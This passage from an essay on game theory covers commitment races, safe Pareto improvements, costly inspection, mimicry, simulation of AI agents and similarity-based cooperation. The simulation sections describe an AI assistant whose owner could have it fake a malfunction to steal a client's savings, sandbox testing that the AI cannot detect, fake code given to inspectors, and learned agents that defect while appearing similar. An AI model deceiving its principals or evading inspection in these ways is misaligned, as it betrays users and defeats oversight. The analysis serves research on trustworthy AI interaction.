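A driver does best by always going straight if the other driver reads that rule first, so each wants to fix the rule before learning the other's. If both do so, they crash. Suppose each driver can either commit immediately to going straight or wait and read the other's rule. Suppose also that if both wait, they play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each an expected payoff of 1.5.

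| | Column commits at once | Column waits and reads |
|---|---|---|
| Row commits at once | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Row waits and reads | 1, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The race to commit is itself a game of Chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each driver commits at once with probability 0.6 and expects a payoff of only 1.2. They crash in 40% of meetings, up from 25% when nobody could commit. Both drivers would be better off if commitments were impossible, but neither gains by being the only one to give up the option. Faster inspection would shorten the time in which both can commit unseen, but they could still commit at the same moment.

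Players in a program game submit their programs simultaneously, so neither can go first, but the same clash can still occur if each expects the other to give way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. They meet only if the assistants pick the same slot out of three, and otherwise both get 0. A meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to the first player and 1 to the second. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each.

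The second player might submit a program that picks slot 2 unless the other program is "always slot 1", in which case it picks slot 1. This would be sensible, since it gets slot 2 against a program that yields and avoids a clash with one that doesn't. If the first player thinks it likely, her best choice is "always slot 1". The second player may reason in the same way and submit "always slot 2". The assistants then pick different slots and nobody meets. Each player chose the best program given their beliefs about the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues call such a pair of choices a "subjective equilibrium", because it doesn't require the beliefs to be correct.

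### Ignoring threats

A driver could try to stay out of the race by ignoring threats, like the woman on Parfit's desert island, and acting as she would have if nobody had threatened her. Suppose she mirrors her partner, swerving if he swerves and going straight if he has committed to going straight. A partner who reads her rule before fixing his own gets 2 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so he has no reason to threaten her.

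If he has already committed himself, she gets 0 instead of the 1 she could have had by yielding. Let s be the probability that he reads her rule in time. Ignoring threats gives her 2s on average, and being a best replier gives her 1, so she should ignore threats only if s is above 1/2. (Whether it would be rational to go through with the crash is the old question about failed threats. A program would do it anyway.)

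She can discourage him without crashing every time. If she swerves for a committed partner slightly less than two thirds of the time, he gets slightly less than 2 on average by committing, compared with 2 by swerving with her. When the deterrent fails, she gets about 0.67 on average instead of 0. This policy beats yielding once s is a little above 1/4.

If both drivers ignore threats and are mirrors that swerve by default, they get 2 each, so the policy works very well. But they have to agree on what counts as a threat. Suppose two farmers must divide ten sacks of grain, and they get nothing if their demands total more than ten. One has the larger field and demands six, because she thinks a fair division would follow acreage. The other thinks they should share equally and demands five. Each believes the other is threatening to ruin the deal to get more than a fair share, and ignores the demand.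 The demands total eleven, so they both get nothing, although she would have preferred five sacks to none and he would have preferred four.

The same thing happens on the road if each driver thinks it is the other's turn to swerve. To the other driver, someone who ignores threats and insists on what she thinks is fair looks just like someone who makes threats. Ignoring threats therefore works when agents share a standard of fairness but can make matters worse when they don't.

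### Falling back when demands clash

Another approach is to make the clash less harmful without settling who gives way. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider players who each have a representative play a game for them. The players may be able to agree on a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have played, and sometimes better off. The players don't have to agree on how the original game would have gone, or even estimate it.

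DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the idea with two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. The parties could instruct their delegates to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Each side then has the same chance of getting the territory without having to fight.

They build the idea into programs that renegotiate. Each player starts with a default program, such as "always slot 1", and wraps it in a longer one that does the following:

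1. It reads the partner's program and checks whether that program renegotiates too. If not, it runs its default.
2. If both renegotiate, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is wasteful, it looks up the better outcome that each program would accept in its place.
4. If both programs name the same outcome, it plays its part in it. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

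In the scheduling example, the defaults "always slot 1" and "always slot 2" clash, and both players get 0. If each program has slot 3 as its fallback, the players meet at slot 3 and get 1 each. A player who adds this fallback loses nothing against a partner who would have yielded, because the programs renegotiate only when the defaults produce a wasteful outcome.

But the players might name different fallbacks. If the first program falls back on slot 1 and the second on slot 2, they have only postponed the conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list several acceptable outcomes and play one on both lists. If the first program lists slots 1 and 3 and the second lists slots 2 and 3, they will both play slot 3.

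Adding a modest outcome to a player's list could weaken her position, because the programs might pick it even when the other player would have accepted an outcome that is better for her. To prevent this, the lists can depend on each other, so that she offers the modest outcome only to partners who would refuse the better one.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well by accepting fallbacks that guarantee both players a minimum. A player's minimum is their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one that no other outcome improves on for both players. The minimum is 1 for each player in the scheduling example and also in Chicken, where the efficient outcomes are the three without a crash. If both drivers add these fallbacks to their programs, a clash of demands leaves neither worse off than if they had given way.

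The main assumption is that nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that a partner would treat a renegotiating program worse than its default when both behave the same way towards that partner. But a driver who relies on threats has a motive to punish renegotiation. Column goes straight because he expects Row to be afraid of crashing. If a crash would bring her 1, she loses nothing by going straight too, and his threat no longer works. He may therefore prefer to announce that he never renegotiates.

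Suppose, too, that both drivers know every crash will be replaced by a payoff of 1 each. Going straight then earns a driver 3 instead of 2 if the other swerves, and either choice earns him 1 if the other goes straight. Both may well go straight and get 1, which is less than the 1.5 they expected when crashes were real. A fallback can therefore make people more aggressive. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares programs while holding each player's beliefs about the other fixed.

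### Softer crashes with the same incentives

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by requiring the improved game to have the same strategic structure as the original. Each player's new payoffs must equal the old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A player who would have gone straight in the old game then has just as much reason to do so in the new one.

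This requirement is hard to meet in Chicken. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, every outcome without a crash has the highest possible total, 4, so none can improve for one driver without getting worse for the other. The payoffs 3, 2 and 1 must therefore stay the same, and the only rescaling that keeps them unchanged also keeps the crash at 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that even side payments between the players don't help in a case like this.

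They found a way round it by bringing in an outsider. Suppose that payoffs can be paid in money. In the Chicken game used here, their scheme would work like this:

1. The drivers bind themselves to swerve on the road whatever happens, which gives them 2 each.
2. They sell an outsider the right to a payment that depends on step 3, and split the price equally.
3. Each secretly writes "straight" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. If only one wrote "straight", the other pays that driver 1, so they end up with 3 and 1. If both wrote "straight", each pays the outsider 2 and is left with 0. If both wrote "swerve", nobody pays.

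Writing on the papers has the same payoffs as driving did, plus half the sale price for each driver. If the outsider expects the drivers to play the mixed equilibrium, the chance that both write "straight" is one in four, so the right to collect 4 in that case is worth 1. Each driver receives 0.5, which raises their expected payoff from 1.5 to 2. Nobody crashes, but a driver who writes "straight" still risks losing as much as in a crash.

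The outsider is making a bet and may lose money. The scheme also requires that the drivers make no commitments about what they will write until after the sale, because otherwise they could raise the price by making the bad outcome more likely. The outsider must not influence what they write, and the price must not affect what they believe about each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest keeping the price hidden until the drivers have finished writing.

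### Who gets the better share

A driver who could bully his partner on the road can still do so when the two write down their choices instead. If he is known always to write "straight" and she gives way, he still gets 2 more than she does. The scheme keeps this advantage deliberately, because he would otherwise have a reason to refuse it. Safe Pareto improvements therefore reduce the damage from clashing threats but preserve the advantage of whoever threatens successfully.

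Renegotiation also doesn't settle how to divide the gains. When the two assistants settle on slot 3, each player gets 1. Slot 1 would give the first player 3 and still give the second 1, and slot 2 would do the reverse. They miss out on the extra 2 because they can't agree on who should get it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players who want different outcomes may do no better than the guaranteed minimum, even if their programs renegotiate repeatedly.

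The players may also have to choose among several safe improvements on the same game. The drivers, for example, could quarrel over the outsider's money, with each demanding 0.8 of the 1 on offer. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested various kinds of improvement on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting players pay each other made improvements much more common in their framework, but it tended to make it harder to agree on one, because the players could then divide the gains in more ways. If the drivers fail to agree on a division, they lose the 0.5 each might have gained and again risk a real crash.

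## The cost of inspecting a partner and of faking trustworthiness

Most of the agents described so far could read a partner's true decision rule without effort. But judging a stranger's character takes time, and a cheat has good reason to look honest. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how many cheats there are, which in turn depends on how much everyone checks.

### A conscience that shows

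The economist Robert Frank, in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), asked what tastes a self-interested person would choose for himself. He might well want a conscience, provided other people could see it. Blushing gives a liar away and embarrasses him, but it also makes people willing to trust him when he doesn't blush.

Frank expanded the idea in *Passions within Reason* (1988). *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) describes the model behind it. People inherit either an honest or a dishonest character and pair up for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Honest people cooperate even when nobody could punish them for cheating, and dishonest people always cheat. Their posture, breathing and facial expressions partly reveal their character. The character with the higher payoff becomes more common. Dishonest people can look honest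 at a glance, so honest people have to give up some of their payoff to look more closely.

Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* explains the argument with a hypothetical case in which every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Cooperators would avoid defectors without any effort, and defectors, left to deal with each other, would die out. If nobody could tell the two apart, however hard they tried, a defector would always earn more than a cooperator, and cooperators would die out.

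Frank's interest is in what happens between these extremes. Let h be the share of cooperators, and take the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 again. Suppose that by paying a cost c, a cooperator can pick out another cooperator to deal with. She then gets 2 − c. If she trusts whoever comes along, she gets 2 with probability h and 0 otherwise, or 2h on average. The two are equal when

h = 1 − c/2.

If c is 0.5, cooperators should inspect when they make up less than 75% of the population and trust without inspecting when they make up more.

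| Share of cooperators | What cooperators do | Cooperators get | Defectors get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Inspect | 1.5 | 1 |
| 90% | Trust blindly | 1.8 | 2.8 |

When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they inspect their partners, so defectors can pair only with each other. Cooperators then do better and become more common. Above 75%, cooperators stop inspecting, defectors exploit them, and the share of cooperators falls. The population therefore keeps returning to 75%, and defectors never disappear. At 75%, cooperators get a payoff of 1.5 whether they inspect or not. Defectors get 1 when cooperators inspect and 2.5 when they don't, so they also average 1.5 if cooperators inspect two thirds of the time.

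The temptation payoff T does not affect the 75%. If T rose from 3 to 5, cheating would be more profitable, but cooperators would only have to inspect more often (five sixths of the time) to keep defectors at a quarter of the population. The 75% does depend on the harm from misplaced trust. If cooperating alone gave −2 instead of 0, blind trust would be worth 4h − 2, and cooperators would go on inspecting until they made up 87.5% of the population. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports that Frank likewise argued that evolution selects for more scrutiny where cheats do more harm. The paper adds that, by the same reasoning, evolution should select for more manipulation where cheating is more profitable.

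### What the 75 per cent depends on

If c is 1 or more, a cooperator who inspects gets no more than the 1 that defectors get from each other, and cooperation cannot recover once it has declined.

The calculation also assumes that inspection is accurate. If one in ten of the partners who pass it are defectors, inspecting is worth 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, so cooperators stop inspecting once they reach 65% of the population. The defectors who pass get 3 each time, which makes it harder for cooperators to reach that share. Gauthier's translucent agents made such mistakes but had no inspection cost, unlike Frank's, who inspect accurately at a cost.

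A less obvious assumption is that a cooperator who bears the cost always finds a good partner, however few there are. Suppose instead that people meet at random, and inspecting a partner, at cost c, only reveals whether he is honest. If he isn't, the inspector defects and gets 1 − c. Inspecting gives her 1 + h − c on average, so she does better to trust blindly once h is above 1 − c. But defectors get 1 while everyone is inspecting, so cooperators gain on them only if h is above c. With c = 0.2, cooperators settle at 80% of the population if they start above 20%, and die out if they start below it. With c = 0.5, they die out wherever they start. Frank's cooperators can start as a tiny minority only because they can find one another.

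### Are emotions hard to fake?

Frank answers the problem of fakes by arguing that the signals come from emotions. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises how guilt can stop someone from cheating when they would gain by it, and how anger can make someone punish a cheat regardless of the harm to themselves. The same feelings show in the face and voice, so an emotion could solve both the assurance problem and the prediction problem.

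Evolutionary biologists commonly object that signals of this kind can be faked. If a gene gave its bearers a green beard and made them help anyone else who had one, a mutant with the beard but without the helpfulness would receive help and give none. It would spread until the beard no longer predicted helpfulness. Koliofotis reports that Andy Gardner and Stuart West argued that Frank's model has this weakness. Frank allowed only honest people who look honest and dishonest people who look dishonest, which are two of the four possible combinations. With the payoffs above, a rare defector who passed every inspection would get 3 each time while cooperators got 1.5.

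Koliofotis defends the book rather than the model. If sympathy causes both the cooperative act and the sympathetic face, a mutation that removes sympathy removes both, and the resulting defector looks like one. He calls this a red beard. A mutation that removed only the cooperative act would have to separate two effects of the same mechanism. Critics can say that the brain may have separate mechanisms for the act and the face, which evolution could alter independently. Koliofotis replies that natural selection usually modifies what is already there, so the mechanisms probably share parts.

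This shows how an emotional signal could stay honest, but not that any has. A person might feel real sympathy, show it, and cheat anyway because the temptation is large, and Koliofotis leaves it to experiments to establish which emotions have reliable signs. The signal could also survive if people could fake it but lost enough by doing so. If cooperators get 1.5 and a rare mimic gets 3 from them, the mimic has no advantage when faking lowers his payoff by more than 1.5 each time.

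*Emotions as strategic signals*, a reply to Frank, argues that emotions are social signals that follow cultural conventions, not inner states as he claims. On this view, they can serve as commitment devices in assurance games but not in Prisoner's Dilemmas. Frank could answer that the material payoffs form the dilemma, and that these payoffs determine who thrives. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has different preferences, much like MacIntosh's leader after he has changed his own preferences.

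### How many mimics will there be?

Frank's defectors inherit their appearance along with their character, but many real impostors choose whether to attempt a deception. Fearon (2013) models this choice in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, using examples such as minors who buy alcohol with fake driving licences. In the model, pretending costs some people more than others, and inspection costs the target something but misses some of the fakes.

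Suppose that checking a licence costs a shop 1, serving a minor costs it 20 in expected fines and lost business, and a check catches half of the fakes. Checking a minor then saves 10 on average, so it is worthwhile if more than one in ten customers who pass for adults are minors. If the share were higher, shops would check more and minors would be put off. If it were lower, shops would check less and more minors would try. In general, the share of mimics settles at

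(cost of inspecting) / (loss from missing a mimic × chance of catching one).

This formula does not include a mimic's gain from passing. If minors became keener to drink, shops would check more often, but the share of minors among apparent adults would stay at one in ten. If the loss from serving a minor doubled, that share would fall to one in twenty. Likewise, in Frank's model, the temptation affects how often cooperators inspect but not how many defectors there are.

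The formula holds only when targets inspect some people and not others. If there are too few potential mimics to worry about, nobody inspects, and everyone who wants to pass does. If the loss from missing a mimic is large enough, targets inspect everyone, and the only people who still mimic are those for whom even a small chance of passing is worth the risk. Raising the stakes for both sides can therefore increase mimicry, then reduce it, then increase it again. Fearon suggests that the middle case may help explain why few people seem to try to pass as members of another group during a genocide, although their lives depend on it.

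### Paying to simulate a partner

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a partner who decides whether to be honest, knowing that the other player may pay to find out. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage them. If she accepts and the AI cooperates, she and Bobble split a $50,000 profit. But Bobble could instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000, so Alice leaves her money in the bank.

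Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. The AI either cannot tell that it is in the sandbox or cannot react to the fact.

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always make the AI cooperate. But then she would be paying $7,000 to learn what she already knew, and would do better to trust it blindly. If she did that, Bobble would steal the money. Certain inspection removes the reason for inspecting, so it cannot last, and the two sides end up randomising:

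- Simulating costs Alice $7,000, and saves her $100,000 if the AI was going to defect. It is exactly worth its cost if Bobble defects 7% of the time.
- Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating. By defecting it gets $150,000 if Alice trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates. The two are equally good for Bobble if she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five.

On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas both gained nothing when she could not simulate. The outcome where both gain nothing is still an equilibrium, because if Bobble is almost certain to defect, Alice walks out without simulating.

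Alice would not simulate more often if simulation became cheaper. At a price of $1,000, she would still simulate five times in six, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble would defect 1% of the time instead of 7%, and Alice's gain would rise to $23,750. Above $20,000, simulation would be too expensive to benefit her.

In some games, the only obstacle is lack of trust in one player, meaning that both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if that player could visibly commit to an act. Kovařík and colleagues prove that letting the other player simulate that player creates an equilibrium that is better for both in every such game (leaving aside some games with ties), as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

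Bobble might also cheat on the inspection by giving Alice fake code or changing the AI afterwards. Even if Alice simulated the code perfectly, she would be simulating a different program from the one Bobble uses.

### When simulation does harm

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. If Alice wins whenever she guesses Bob's number, Bob does not want her to see it in advance. In some other games, the ability to simulate hurts the simulator. In Chicken, for example, a driver who can see that the other is committed to going straight does best to swerve. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which Row can simulate Column.

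| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Column plays left because it gives him a higher payoff whatever Row does. Row plays down and gets 2. If Column knows that Row will simulate him, he can play right, and her best reply is then up, which gives her 1 and him 2. Being able to simulate therefore leaves Row worse off, even if simulation is free and optional.

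Cheap simulation leaves both players worse off in a game about a joint business. Two partners can earn 100 each, and the second then protects the profits with a password. Without simulation, the first partner doesn't try to guess it, because a wrong guess means prison. If she could cheaply simulate his choice of password, she would steal the money. He foresees this and refuses to go into business with her.

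Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which the players benefit only when simulation has a moderate cost. The game would be unfair to one player if the other could never be simulated, and unfair to the other if they always could be, and either player can refuse to take part. They also prove that determining whether simulation will help is computationally hard for arbitrary games, although it is easy when simulation costs little and the game has no ties or other coincidences among its payoffs.

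### Partners that randomise unpredictably

A programmer who runs an AI in a sandbox can see exactly what it will do, unless the AI uses randomness that she cannot predict. In that case, she learns only how likely it is to cooperate. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) show in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that this can make simulation useless.

In their version, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it defects, it takes the $100,000. Simulating the robot first costs Alice $2,000. If Bob planned to submit a robot that always cooperates, he would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still lend to it after simulating. By the same reasoning, he would keep lowering the rate towards 100/120, or about 83%, where Alice's expected gain from lending is zero.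 Just above that rate she still lends, because she has already spent the $2,000, but her expected gain is too small to cover it. She would therefore not simulate in the first place, and in the only equilibrium she walks out.

Bob's freedom to randomise therefore costs him $20,000. Alice could stop him if she could commit to simulating and to rejecting any robot that cooperated less than 99% of the time. But once she saw a robot that cooperated 98% of the time, rejecting it would be against her interest, so she faces the assurance problem too. Kovařík and colleagues assume that she always best responds to what she finds. They prove that in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own, this kind of simulation cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both players.

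Simulation helps again if Alice has a safer way to trust the robot. Suppose she can trust it partially, gaining $10,000 if it cooperates and losing $25,000 if it defects, and the robot can't tell which kind of trust she has chosen. If the robot's cooperation rate falls below 75/85, or about 88%, she switches from full to partial trust. The switch is bad for Bob, so he doesn't let the rate fall below that point. At that rate, either kind of trust earns Alice about $5,900 on average.

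Bob still has an incentive to cheat if Alice doesn't simulate, so both sides randomise as before. When simulation costs $2,000, Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. On average, Alice gains about $3,400 after paying for simulation, and Bob gains about $17,200.

This weaker kind of simulation also helps when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. If two similar deals are available and both players must choose the same one, Alice can simulate the robot to see which it will choose. Weaker simulation can also be better than exact prediction when privacy matters. In the password game, a partner who learned only that the password was random would be no closer to guessing it, so the business could go ahead.

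### Who pays for the cheats

Frank's defectors and Bobble both survive because nobody will keep paying for inspections that find nothing. The models differ in who decides to cheat and who bears the cost.

| | Frank's population | Alice and Bobble |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to cheat | Inherited | Chosen by Bobble |
| Whether to inspect | Chosen by cooperators | Chosen by Alice |
| What adjusts when inspection is rare | The share of defectors, over generations | The chance that the AI defects |
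| Cheating at the costs used above | 25% | 7% |
| Payoff if trust were free and safe | 2 each | $25,000 each |
| Payoff with costly inspection | 1.5 for both types | $16,250 for Alice, $25,000 for Bobble |

The two rates of cheating can't be compared directly, because the stakes differ and Frank's inspectors can look for another partner. Hume's farmers are a closer comparison. If the helper could simulate the neighbour by giving up c of her payoff, the neighbour would cheat with probability c, because the helper is better off by 1 if she stays at home when she detects a cheat. In Frank's model the share of defectors is c/2, because an inspector is better off by 2 if she finds a cooperator instead.

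In Frank's model, everyone gains when the cost of scrutiny, c, falls. Cooperators and defectors both get 2 − c, so if c fell from 0.5 to 0.2, there would be fewer defectors, but each would get 1.8 instead of 1.5. Bobble, however, gains nothing when simulation becomes cheaper, as long as Alice is already willing to pay for it. Bobble gets $25,000 at any price below $20,000, while Alice bears both the programmer's fee and the losses when she trusts blindly and the AI defects. Bobble would have a reason to make its code easier to inspect only if Alice would otherwise walk out.

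## Cooperating on partial information about a partner

Agents usually know much less about each other than a programmer who can watch a whole AI program run in a sandbox. One agent may hear a rumour that the other has changed its plans, or notice only that the two are alike. Such limited information can still sustain cooperation, provided it helps one agent predict how the other will act.

### Plans that may leak

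*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain, and being sued is expensive. Each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak in time for the other firm to respond. If a firm gains 1 by suing and loses 2 by being sued, the payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, with 2 subtracted from each.

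In the original numbers, suppose Row plans to cooperate and expects Column to cooperate too. She believes that if she switched to defecting, Column would find out with probability ε and would then defect as well. She gets 2 by keeping to her plan. If she switches, she gets 1 if the news leaks and 3 if it doesn't, for an average of 3 − 2ε. Cooperating is therefore her best reply when ε is above 1/2. For any Prisoner's Dilemma, the probability of a leak has to exceed

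(T − R) / (T − P).

The greater the temptation T, the more likely a leak has to be for Row to cooperate. If T were 5, ε would have to exceed 3/4. The sucker's payoff S doesn't appear in the condition, because Row assumes that Column will cooperate unless he catches her defecting.

Once Column knows that Row will defect, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. His payoffs alone give him reason to respond as she fears, so he would not regret carrying out the threat.

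Gauthier's translucent agents reveal a standing disposition, whereas these players may reveal a change of plan. Halpern and Pass therefore redefine a best reply. Normally, a player compares her acts without changing what she expects her partner to do. Under their definition, she compares what she expects if she keeps to her intended act with what she expects if she switches, allowing for her partner to behave differently in each case.

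They then ask what can happen if all the players are rational in this sense, believe that the others would stay rational even if they themselves switched acts, believe that the others believe this, and so on. Players rule out any act whose highest possible payoff is lower than the lowest possible payoff of some other act. They then repeat the test on the acts that remain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can yield as much as 2 and defecting as little as 1, so both acts survive. Common belief in rationality therefore allows translucent players to cooperate but does not require them to.

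Each player needs only a belief about what would happen if she switched, which is less than players need in Howard's metagames or Tennenholtz's program games. She doesn't choose a response to every rule her partner might adopt, and she can't read her partner's plan.

Whether that belief is reasonable depends on timing. A leak deters Row only if it reaches Column before he acts. If she can switch after he has committed, ε is zero and she should defect. Halpern and Pass do not model the order of events, because Column's response could leak too, then Row's response to that, and so on without end. They consider only what each player believes would happen once everyone had stopped changing plans.

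### Why people might cooperate with strangers

Many people cooperate in experiments where they play once, through a computer, with someone they will never meet. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) suggest that these people carry over a belief from everyday life that a guilty face or a careless remark might reveal their intention to defect. The belief doesn't fit the laboratory, where nobody can see them.

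In their model, a player who intends to cooperate believes that a partner would notice a switch with probability α, and that a partner who noticed nothing would cooperate with probability β. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, she expects 2β from cooperating. If she defects, her partner cooperates only if he was going to and also notices nothing, so she expects 1 + 2(1 − α)β. Cooperating is better when

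αβ > 1/2.

If α is 0.8, she has to think her partner more than 62.5% likely to cooperate. If α is 1/2 or less, even certainty that he will cooperate is not enough. More generally, the condition is αβb > c, where c is what a player gives up by cooperating and b is what her partner gains. This fits the experimental finding that people cooperate more when b is larger and less when c is larger.

The same idea explains why group size can have opposite effects in different games. In a public goods game, the players contribute money to a pool, which grows and is then shared equally. Suppose α and β are both 1/2 and each player gets back half of every dollar in the pool. Contributing is then a best reply only in groups of six or more, because each additional member is another person who might notice a free rider and stop contributing. When firms compete on price, however, the cheapest firm makes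 all the sales, so a firm that keeps its price high needs every competitor to do the same. If each competitor does so with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them do is 90% with one competitor but 39% with nine. Experiments have found that contributions to public goods rise with group size and that high prices become rarer as firms are added.

Capraro and Halpern also use the model to explain an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. About 90% of people defected when they knew what their partner had chosen, but only 63% did when they didn't know. A partner who has already chosen can no longer respond to a leak, so knowing his choice removes the reason to cooperate.

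This evidence does not show that people think they are translucent. Capraro and Halpern point out that a rival theory, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, accounts for the same patterns in these games. They did not measure α, which would be a more direct test. The finding that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies gives the translucency account some indirect support. But if α is only a mistaken belief, the cooperation it produces is easy to exploit. A player who knows that the computer hides her gets 3 from a partner who thinks it doesn't.

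### Cooperating with similar partners

An agent's information about its partner can also be accurate but very limited. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study players who submit policies to act for them. Each policy receives only a single number measuring how different the two policies are. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might infer it from what they know of each other's origins.

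Under the simplest useful policy, a player cooperates if the number it sees is at most its threshold θ, and otherwise defects. Suppose this number is the distance between the two players' thresholds, |θ₁ − θ₂|, plus noise drawn separately for each player and uniformly between 0 and 1. If Row's threshold is 0.5 and Column's is 0.75, each sees 0.25 plus noise, so Row cooperates with probability 0.25 and Column with probability 0.5.

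If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose Row lowers hers by a small amount d. This makes her policy stricter and the two policies less alike, so her probability of cooperating falls by 2d. Column's policy is also affected by the greater difference, but its threshold has not changed, so its probability of cooperating falls by only d. The table shows the change in Row's payoff if cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by either 2, as in the game used so far, or 3.

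| Row's threshold | Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's payoff if the benefit is 2 | Row's payoff if the benefit is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the benefit is at least twice the cost. In the game used so far, the benefit is exactly twice the cost, so Row neither gains nor loses by lowering her threshold to 0.5. Cooperation is much safer when the benefit is 3. Raising Row's threshold above Column's never helps her, because it makes the policies less alike without making hers cooperate any less.

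With this noise, the players are in equilibrium whenever their thresholds are equal and between 0 and 1. For example, if both thresholds are 0.4, each player cooperates 40% of the time. The players are also in equilibrium if both thresholds are so low that their policies always defect.

The shape of the noise matters but the amount doesn't, since players can respond to twice as much noise by doubling their thresholds. If the noise follows a bell curve and the benefit is 2, two equal thresholds are in equilibrium only if they are at or below the curve's peak. Each policy then cooperates at most half the time, and each player gets at most 1.5.

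A forged reading is more damaging than a noisy one. Suppose Row can submit a policy that always defects, and Column's policy sometimes receives a forged difference of zero. If the forgery works 60% of the time, Row gets an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, more than the 2 she gets by cooperating. As with leaks, Column's policy has to detect her defection more than half the time to make cooperating the better choice for her.

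As with readable decision functions, the players don't have to settle the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists, because a player who changes her threshold changes the number her partner's policy takes as input.

### Does similarity lead to equal shares?

Players who can read each other's programs have far too many equilibria, including very unequl ones. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that players who see only a single number calculated from their two policies can have just as many, if there is no restriction on how the number is calculated. Any outcome that gives both players at least their guaranteed minimum is possible, because the number can be 0 for exactly the agreed pair of policies and 1 for every other pair. For example, Row might always cooperate while Column cooperates only two thirds of the time.

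But that number is a poor measure of similarity, since it would be 1 for two copies of Row's policy. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore add three conditions. Copies must look at least as similar as any other pair, the measure must treat the players alike, and a player must be able to look very different from her partner while acting as she likes. They prove that in symmetric games where each act adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, such as this Prisoner's Dilemma, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. The main idea of the proof is that a player who was getting less than her partner could often do better by submitting a copy of her partner's policy.

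The restriction to such games is important. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players who cooperate also play a version of Chicken for an extra payoff. Similarity can get them to cooperate, but it doesn't settle which of them gives way in Chicken. The measure's symmetry matters too. If Column sometimes sees a difference between identical policies and Row never does, Column's policy occasionally defects by mistake while Row cooperates, so Column gets more than Row because he has worse information.

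### Training neural networks to cooperate

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each network produced a mathematical function. A function closer to one target helped the partner more, and a function closer to another target helped the network itself more. Helping raised the partner's payoff by five times as much as it lowered the helper's own. Each network's payoff was −1 if both cooperated and −5 if both defected. Each network received a noisy measure of how much the two networks' outputs differed.

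In 26 runs, the networks started from random settings and took turns improving their own payoffs against each other. They generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network gains nothing by cooperating with similar partners unless its partner already does the same, and two random networks are very unlikely to start that way.

In another 28 runs, each network first trained separately, against copies of itself and against randomly generated opponents. It learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect as the difference grew. The networks then trained against each other as before, and in 26 runs they settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the two networks in a run usually received almost the same payoff.

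So networks can find these equilibria after a suitable first stage of training. But they cooperated almost fully after that stage and quickly began to cooperate less in the second. A random network is also easy to tell from a copy, so the first stage may not prepare a network for an opponent that has learned to defect while looking similar. It probably also helped that the benefit was five times the cost, since the threshold policies require only twice the cost.

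### When inspection changes nothing

A single number is enough in these games because a player can't become less cooperative without changing it. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about what happens when players can hide that they have become less cooperative.

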